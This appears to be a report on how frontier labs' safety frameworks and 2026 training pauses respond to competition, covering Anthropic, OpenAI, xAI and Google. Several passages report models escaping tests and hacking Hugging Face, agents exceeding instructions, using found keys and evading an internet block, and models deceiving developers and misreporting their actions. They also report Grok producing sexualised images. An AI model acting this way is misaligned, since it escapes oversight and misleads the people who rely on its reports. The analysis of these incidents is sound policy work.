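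Anthropic's policy change is the clearest case of a lab citing competition as its reason for weakening a written safety commitment. This explanation is probably incomplete, because the old policy would have forced a pause only if Anthropic couldn't build the required safeguards in time. The standards it now recommends for automated research are extremely demanding, and it may have doubted that it could meet them soon. That doubt would explain why Anthropic expected to have to choose whether to pause, which it was unwilling to do because of its rivals.

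In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now thought lab promises were worthless. Many expected the company to keep making some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. He asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The question matters even if the change was honest, because Anthropic had hoped to raise standards by example, and abandoning a promise could encourage other labs to do the same.

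### What Anthropic still promises about rivals

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

The policy includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
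- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first commitment resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take only as much precaution as its lead allows. The second is a form of conditional cooperation, because Anthropic offers to be careful if everyone else is. Neither covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when people would most want a lab to have a rule. The commitments also require clear or strong evidence about rivals' unreleased models and private safety work, which a lab will often lack. If Anthropic is unsure, neither commitment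 clearly obliges it to wait. In April it added that it might pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, but that leaves the choice to the company.

Under the policy, a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling is a demanding test because it means making two years' normal progress in one. If compute and algorithms together normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, they would have to make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective in that time.

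The July revision made clear that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic said it was trying to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement but had found this difficult to define. A threshold that is harder to reach also postpones the commitments that depend on it.

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said in a filing for its share sale that it based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it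 plausible that Anthropic's models were already past the company's early warning threshold in mid-July, though METR agreed that their catastrophic risk was low.

It isn't clear that the announcement triggered either promise to delay. If a highly capable model is imminent, Anthropic meets the first half of the first commitment, but it would struggle to show that no competitor is close, because OpenAI had rated its newest model High for AI self-improvement within days. It would also be hard to find strong evidence that every competitor can contain catastrophic risk after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic is therefore probably in a close race, which its commitments don't cover. It can still choose caution. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new frontier models at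 the end of November so that its safety measures could keep up.

### How the frameworks compare

The table sets OpenAI's framework beside Anthropic's current one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What may be weaker because of rivals | Safeguards in any tracked field, at High or Critical | The standard for going ahead with the most advanced models |
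| Minimum that remains | More protection than the careless rival has | The measures Anthropic plans regardless of rivals |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designated person, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
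| Must the company publish it? | Yes, with information to support its claim | Yes, in a Risk Report that may have redactions |
| Can rivals make the rules stricter? | No provision | Yes, if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures |
| Who can change the policy | Leadership, after the Safety Advisory Group's review | The board, in consultation with the Trust |

Anthropic's policy has stronger checks than OpenAI's on using rivals' behaviour to justify a decision. If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how that affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. OpenAI's policy sets a clearer minimum because the company must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, while Anthropic says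 only that it broadly expects to lead the industry.

Other labs make similar comparisons. In a December 2025 study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve companies they assessed measured risk relative to competitors. They warned that this could allow the companies' standards to weaken together.

All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, which makes competitor clauses more troubling. A company that promises only to keep risk "acceptable" can loosen its standard to match its rivals' without any visible change, whereas everyone could see it move from, for example, a stated one in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe to one in 1,000. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

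Governance had the most room for improvement. The median company scored 20%, while a company that combined its peers' best practices would have scored 75%. Part of that gap may reflect how new the companies' policies are, and part may be due to commercial pressure, since appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no new research but can slow a launch. Anthropic earned its top score for the policy that version 3 has since replaced.

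### A rival releases an unprotected model

Suppose a rival releases, without filters or monitoring, a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a model of similar ability ready to launch.

OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival's model is dangerous, presumably by running its own biological evaluations on it and trying to get harmful answers. The Safety Advisory Group would then consider whether weakening the safeguards on OpenAI's model would meaningfully add to the risk. Someone could argue that it wouldn't, because a terrorist can already use the rival's model. A colleague could reply that far more people use ChatGPT, or that OpenAI's model gives better advice. If leadership accepted the first argument, OpenAI could drop some of its monitoring, announce the change, and still have stronger safeguards than a rival that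 has none.

Anthropic's policy commits it to maintain its protections against known biological weapons whatever other companies do. To weaken them, Anthropic would have to change the policy, get the board's approval, and publish a record of the differences.

The comparison changes if the rival's model can automate AI research and is just as badly protected. On paper, OpenAI is stricter about this more distant danger, while Anthropic is stricter about the nearer one. Anthropic's first commitment to delay wouldn't apply, because it has no lead, and neither would the second, because the rival isn't careful. Anthropic could go ahead after completing its planned measures, provided that its board and the Trust approved any argument that relied heavily on the rival's behaviour. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The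 competitor clause covers Critical models as well as High ones, so OpenAI might be able to accept a lower standard, but it would have to announce this and stay above the rival.

### Does holding back alone achieve anything?

The case for these exceptions is strongest for deliberate misuse. An attacker will choose the easiest model to exploit, so one lab's filters do little good while an equally capable model is available without any. Strict filters might even make things slightly worse if they annoy honest customers and drive them to the unprotected model. Even then, the argument holds only if the rival's model is as capable and will stay available.

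The argument that competitors already pose the same risk works much less well for accidents. If OpenAI's model escapes its test environment and attacks another company, the fact that a rival's model might do the same doesn't reduce the damage. Suppose four labs each have an independent 1% chance per year of catastrophically losing control of a model. The total risk of at least one such accident is about 3.9% per year. If one lab relaxes its precautions and its own risk rises to 2%, the total rises to 4.9%, and that lab can say it added only one percentage point to an existing danger. If all four do this, each can make the same argument about as reasonably, but the total risk nearly doubles, to 7.8%.

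OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers all its tracked fields, including AI self-improvement, where loss of control is one of the main dangers. Its condition about overall risk should prevent the worst effects if OpenAI applies it strictly. But "meaningfully" is vague, and a company that wants to launch will be tempted to call the risk it adds small compared with the total.

Anthropic's version of the defence is mostly about influence. A lab that stops can't study the newest models or shape the rules, a familiar argument for staying at the frontier. But a lab would lose little influence during a short pause, so this is a better argument for limiting how long a lab should wait than for having no fixed rule for waiting.

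Critics of the exceptions are right that one lab's exception can encourage others to add their own, because labs read and copy each other's policies. OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew on Meta's framework in choosing which risks to track. Good practices have spread this way, and exceptions could too. But the order in which labs added exceptions doesn't show that one caused another. A promise also gives rivals little reassurance if the lab would break it under pressure. Conditional promises like Anthropic's second commitment may be more believable, but they help only if labs can check each other's safety work and at least one lab is willing to be careful first.

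### What the law limits

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, including for models they use only internally. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This makes it harder for a company to weaken its framework quietly, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a company may still lower its standards openly. If its framework already includes an exception based on what competitors do, it can use that exception without breaking the framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require large developers to publish frameworks.

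European law regulates the content of safety frameworks more closely. A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. A signatory that weakened its framework below those criteria in response to a rival could no longer use the code to show compliance.

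Both companies keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents they use to comply with the law. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for compliance, and Anthropic uses separate compliance frameworks where laws such as SB 53 set their own definitions. A company can therefore drop an ambitious voluntary promise without changing the document that regulators enforce. But companies would probably make fewer promises if breaking any of them could lead to a fine.

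## Releases and training runs that labs held back

Labs were holding models back before any of them had a safety framework. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, then spent months on further training and testing before launching it. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It later explained that it began offering Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Both models came out on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Anthropic held Claude back for about a year and gave up the chance to launch first, but it released the model once other labs had caught up, so this kind of restraint lasts only while a lab is ahead.

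Labs held back much more in 2026, when they were also losing senior staff and launching models very quickly. The table lists the main American cases. In each one, the company made the decision itself.

| What the lab held back | Stated reason | How long | What rivals were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April) | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | No general release; selected organisations got access | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that month |
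| Frontier training (OpenAI, from July) | Its models had broken into Hugging Face | Still paused in mid-August | Other labs' models had also escaped from tests |
| Frontier training (OpenAI, September) | Agents had exceeded their instructions and got around an internet block | 11 days | Anthropic and Meta had strong new models on sale |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September) | More deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its task | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | Some users promised to switch to Anthropic |
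| Pretraining of the next model (Anthropic, November) | To improve security and alignment | At least six weeks | OpenAI had just launched GPT-6.2 Astra |
| General release of new frontier models (Anthropic, November) | Misuse filters below standard | Until the filters improve | As above |

### Limited and late releases

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but decided not to offer it to the general public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. Amodei includes this delay in his list of costly choices. Limiting access protected the public from misuse by strangers, but it did much less to reduce the risk that the model would do something nobody had asked for, because Anthropic's staff and partners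 were already using it.

The Chinese developer Z.ai waited about two weeks before publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter after launch, but nobody can recall published weights, so even two weeks of extra testing could be valuable. The delay is weak evidence of caution, though, because a developer can also make money by selling access to a model before giving it away. American labs were also ahead at the time, so Z.ai had no lead to lose by waiting.

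### OpenAI stops training twice

The public learned in July 2026 that unreleased OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. The models had left a test environment where OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had spent months training models that shared what amounted to a message board, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the attack.

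Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, that OpenAI halted development of its models in September. Heath (2026) had reported in TIME on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Condon counts the September halt as the second in three months, so the July and August reports presumably describe the same pause.

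The second one followed more trouble with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal websites. In one, agents found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, though all the data turned out to be public. In another, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The evaluator Transluce also said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. Hours after its disclosure, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

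OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), which says that experimental models had got around a block on internet access. If those dates are right, the pause began around 20 September, several days before OpenAI announced it. The company announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. It said it had tightened security and barred the models from the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public therefore knew little about whether OpenAI was training, even though the pause was meant to reassure them.

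A training pause also doesn't stop a lab from selling models it has already trained. All of OpenAI's September launches came after TIME's report, and by Radar Digital's dates the last two fell within the second pause. The pause therefore cost OpenAI less revenue than one might assume. Stopping the training was still sensible, because experimental models inside the company had caused this trouble.

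### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger commercial sacrifice. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and use it in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Gangwar reported that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at doing tasks without human help. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

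Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons publicly. The new model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions honestly, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions. These two faults are worse together because a user can correct an agent that admits overstepping, but may never find out about one that oversteps and then gives a false account of what it did.

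Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. Who made the final decision isn't public, but under the company's framework it would have been Altman or someone he had designated. Despite the earlier departures, people inside OpenAI objected shortly before a planned launch and got it delayed. Only days later, the company dismissed three safety researchers.

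In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for scrapping the model but thinks a private company shouldn't be making the decision. Jackson points out that users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, that Anthropic might take advantage of the delay, and that Google, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI had strong incentives to rush out models of their own. Some people would suspect a publicity stunt, but Jackson doubts it would have been a good one, because investors showed signs of reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

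The cancellation is less impressive as evidence of a high standard, because OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale and had serious problems. On the day of the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. It had also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. If a lab's standard for its last release was too low, refusing to release anything worse can prevent a further decline but doesn't correct that standard.

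OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for future versions while it worked on the faults. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. By cancelling GPT-6.1, OpenAI therefore lost a few weeks at the front of the market and had to do some extra training, but it did not lose its whole investment in the model. That makes it easier to believe that the company would make the same decision again.

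### The staff letter and Coxon's resignation

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026, the same month the Hugging Face break-in became public. The letter has since reached 1,386 signatures. The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask for a slowdown.

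The letter's signatories were unusually senior. They included several of the best-known people to leave OpenAI, such as Sutskever, Schulman, Achiam and Zhao. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Jain also signed, as did Amodei and several other Anthropic founders. Zhao warned that the idea would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and left the industry. Coxon said that people building AI privately believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. The White House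 objected. Later that month, Donald Trump and China's president agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The dates are consistent with a sequence in which a break-in led to a letter, the letter to a resignation, the resignation to an essay, and the essay to the cancellation of a model. The evidence is stronger for some of these links than for others.

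The cancellation has the clearest cause, because Jain named the behaviour that the tests had found. OpenAI would have had good reason to withhold a model with those results even if nobody had written an essay. The public mood may have affected how bad a result had to be before OpenAI acted on it. A year earlier, OpenAI might have launched the same model with a warning in its system card, but this can't be checked.

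OpenAI says it paused training both times in response to incidents. Embarrassment could instead explain the July pause, which came after the break-in became public. It is a weaker explanation for the September pause. That pause came on the day of another disclosure, but Radar Digital's dates suggest that OpenAI stopped training before it told anyone about the government websites.

The letter's effect is harder to determine. It is about automated research, not models escaping from tests, and when Anthropic endorsed it, the company cited its own research on self-improving AI from the month before. Collecting more than a thousand signatures also takes time, so the organisers had probably started before most people had heard about the break-in. The break-in seems to have had more influence on what happened next. According to Mowshowitz, details of the incident emerged while people were debating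 the letter and made many of them far more alarmed about how closely labs were supervising their models.

Coxon resigned just before Amodei published his essay, but Amodei had signed the July letter weeks earlier, so Coxon can't have been the reason he took the subject seriously. The letter asked only for the ability to slow down, however, and by September Amodei wanted labs to slow down. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced over the previous few months, and the first of his two reasons is how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer. That may fully explain the change, but a chief executive is unlikely to cite a former employee's public warning as a reason. Coxon's warning alarmed Congress and the press, which must have made it more attractive to publish the essay when he did.

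The resignation had an effect outside the labs. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the leader of the House Democrats said that September that AI regulation would be a top priority, and that voters' hostility to AI was a defining issue in November's elections. Coxon also kept up the pressure on Anthropic, speaking to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day it began trading on the stock market. If a resignation can help turn politicians and the public towards regulation, an account that covers only the team left behind will miss some of its effect on safety.

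Johnson also reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal tests during the summer. These labs had lost staff at different times, and some had lost far fewer safety leaders than OpenAI. The escapes are therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's departures caused its trouble. More capable models and weak containment across the industry better explain the escapes, and also why several labs became more cautious within a few months of each other.

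### What Anthropic delayed in November

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. It announced several separate steps that Anthropic had taken, which some news reports conflated and described as a six-week delay in releasing a model.

- It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. This had already pushed back some launches.
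- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

Amodei said Anthropic delayed training for six weeks to give itself time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's. Anthropic could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

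The company had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was transferring more than 100 others, including senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). These transfers may turn out to be the most important of the changes, because the delay ends in January, whereas Amodei described the first group's transfer as indefinite, and because the company gives up a lot by taking experienced people off the work that produces its next model.

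Readers on LessWrong, where StanislavKrym posted the passage, were divided about the delay. One asked how anyone could know it wasn't "safety-washing". A lab that has just finished pretraining one group of models would normally spend the next few weeks on the later stages of training, so it could announce a pause and lose almost nothing. Another replied that Amodei's statement was so public that an employee would expose it if it were false. A third noted that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to safety problems that autumn, so the delay would hurt Anthropic less than it would have in the spring.

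A training schedule dated before the decision would answer the first reader's question. The new evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture could also help, because Anthropic had given them access similar to an employee's. Some of them may be able to see whether the computers intended for pretraining are idle or being used for something else.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the delay, eleven days after a flotation that had raised $81 billion. Investors may think that a careful lab is worth more, which would support Amodei's claim that the market can reward safety. But over the same weekend there were rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and one morning's price can't show whether investors were rewarding caution or buying shares in a company that they thought had an extraordinary model.

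In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, estimates how long the six-week delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The group's model gives a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run, not its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks finding better training methods, so the model they start training in January may be better than the one they would have started in November.

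Anthropic's stated reason for the delay was different from what that estimate measures. If the company spends the six weeks making its weights harder to steal, it gets all of that security work before the new model exists, even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. The delay does very little to slow down the industry, and is best judged by whether Anthropic's security and alignment are better in January.

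The 14-day wait could matter more, though it looks trivial by comparison. Under this rule, a model that Anthropic finishes on 1 March couldn't help improve its successors until 15 March. The wait applies to each new model, so the delays add up. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Anthropic has promised only a trial, and the benefit depends on the company continuing the practice when progress is fastest and each two-week delay would set it back the most.

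### Proposals for limits on every lab

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would slow every American frontier lab together, rather than Anthropic stopping alone. It would require risk assessments whenever a lab starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, testing by the government or licensed organisations, and outside evaluators with access like an employee's. The government could block releases, internal use and training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

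Two further parts of the plan would limit the speed of development. One, a longer version of Anthropic's own experiment, would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve the next. The other would hold back the most advanced models until safety caught up. Amodei considers two ways to do this: capping the computing power that labs use for AI research, or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He prefers blocking models because it gives labs an incentive to develop the safeguards that would let them continue.

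Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal on the same day. The Next Web reported that they want labs to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

Both plans let a lab go further once it can show that it is ready. They differ mainly in who would enforce the rules and what they would measure. Amodei relies on a law and a government agency, whereas Altman and Brockman start from an agreement between companies. Amodei would judge models by their dangerous abilities and add a fixed wait even for models that pass every test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measure for Altman and Brockman's plan.

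Perplexity is easy to calculate. As a model reads a text, it gives a probability to each possible next word. If it typically gives the correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and if that probability rises to one in four, perplexity falls to 4. Labs could adopt the measure quickly because they already use it to track pretraining. A single number also leaves less to argue about than a long report on dangerous abilities.

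Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that a perplexity limit would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This stage can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab at its limit could keep building more dangerous agents and still comply. This is a serious flaw, since the models that caused the trouble in 2026 were agents carrying out long tasks.

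The waiting period also has a loophole. It applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab could avoid it by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. Lifland likes the idea and estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and AI that does nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. But those figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

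Lifland also prefers a cap on research computing power to Amodei's conditional blocking. Blocking requires somebody to decide whether a lab's safety case is good enough, and the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle such disputes. An inspector would find it much easier to count chips. But as Amodei recognizes, a cap treats careful and careless labs alike and gives neither a reason to improve its safeguards. It would also get weaker as researchers found ways to do more with the same chips.

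The deepest disagreement is about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he opens with this claim and asserts it more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowing down, far longer than America's lead over China, so he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate an international deal. If Lifland is right, a law that binds only American labs would use up that lead long before enough time had passed. Amodei's September essay did call for coordination with China, but he wants it alongside export controls on chips, which may make China less willing to agree.

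Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that AI companies can restrain their own industry. Karpf observed in response to the September essay that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei had compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replied that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November proposal partly meets this objection because it includes a law that could block training. The kind of agreement between labs that Altman and Brockman describe would not meet it unless governments decided to enforce the agreement.

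## How other labs fared after losing founders and senior researchers

Every founder of xAI except Elon Musk has left, while Anthropic appears to have kept all seven of its founders. xAI also scores much worse than Anthropic in the main public ratings of safety work, as we would expect if losing senior people weakens that work. But the order of events at xAI suggests that it was neglecting safety before most of the departures, and Google, Meta and OpenAI fit the pattern less well.

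### xAI without its co-founders

Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders. All eleven had left by 28 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). The last two to leave were Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, and Ross Nordeen, one of Musk's closest aides. Musk's rocket company SpaceX had bought xAI a month earlier, at a valuation of $250 billion.

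The founders said little about safety when they left. Greg Yang gave health reasons (Fortune, 2026). Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba resigned in the same week of February 2026 and spoke well of the company. But Musk wrote that "we had to part with some people" in a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", so some of the departures that winter may have been dismissals. In March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026).

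Two former employees gave The Verge a harsher account, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said many colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok, the company's chatbot, because of its sexual content and lack of safety standards. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship. A copy of The Verge's article, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, adds that xAI made many of its decisions about what to ship in a group chat that included Musk and the whole company.

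xAI had very few safety staff to lose. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, report that two or three people worked on preventing major harms for most of 2025, while rivals had dozens. Safety teams at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images, and had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. Three senior leaders responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December 2025.

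That same month, xAI built its image editor into X and let anyone with an account use it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations, and some countries banned Grok. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that xAI fixed bugs immediately when people tricked Grok. X and xAI then restricted the feature in places where sexualised images are illegal.

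The problem predates the three December departures, though they may have removed the last people with enough authority to object. One person who worked on the image generator told the Post that users had often asked Grok to undress people since the spring of 2025, and that it complied about 90% of the time. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that xAI released the model that July without a system card. Nine of Musk's eleven co-founders were still at the company then, and most of the founders left months later. Devin Kim, the engineer who is suing xAI, alleges that it dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

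Competition explains more. Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's list of popular free apps, and Musk pressed staff to increase the number of seconds people spent talking to it. He told a staff meeting in February 2026 that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). The image scandal seems to have helped the product. Grok entered the top ten, and average daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. Publicity and a new model may account for some of that rise, but it still counts against the expectation that customers will punish a careless lab.

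After the scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. It found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 in September, and *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that it included safety improvements.

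### Google's ethics team and its star researchers

In 2020, before any lab had a safety framework, Google had a dispute with Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru had co-written a paper that year about the risks of large language models, including biased training data, high energy use and text fluent enough to mislead people. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and in December Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she says Google fired her.

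Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and fell below the company's standard for publication. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Google dismissed Mitchell the following February, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru. Samy Bengio, who managed both women, resigned in April 2021. Google put another executive, Marian Croak, in charge of a wider responsible AI group and said it would double the number of researchers to about 200.

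Google lost the leaders of its ethics research but planned to employ more people in the field. It kept its chatbots from the public for about two years after Mitchell's dismissal, and it loosened its reviews and opened Bard only after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If Gebru and Mitchell had been the main obstacle to a launch, Google would probably have launched much sooner, so this episode is some of the best evidence that a rival's move can matter more than a departure. That conclusion calls for caution because Google also had a commercial reason to wait, since an unreliable chatbot could have damaged its search business, and because the dismissals may have left the remaining reviewers less able to resist pressure to launch in 2023.

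Noam Shazeer, who worked on language models, and John Jumper, who worked on predicting the shapes of proteins, left Google DeepMind in June 2026. Neither ran safety testing. Axios points out that researchers of this rank know which ideas are worth pursuing and how to run enormous experiments, and that one prominent departure can set off others. Losing them could slow Google's research or make its managers more anxious about falling behind, but it seems unlikely to weaken safety evaluations directly.

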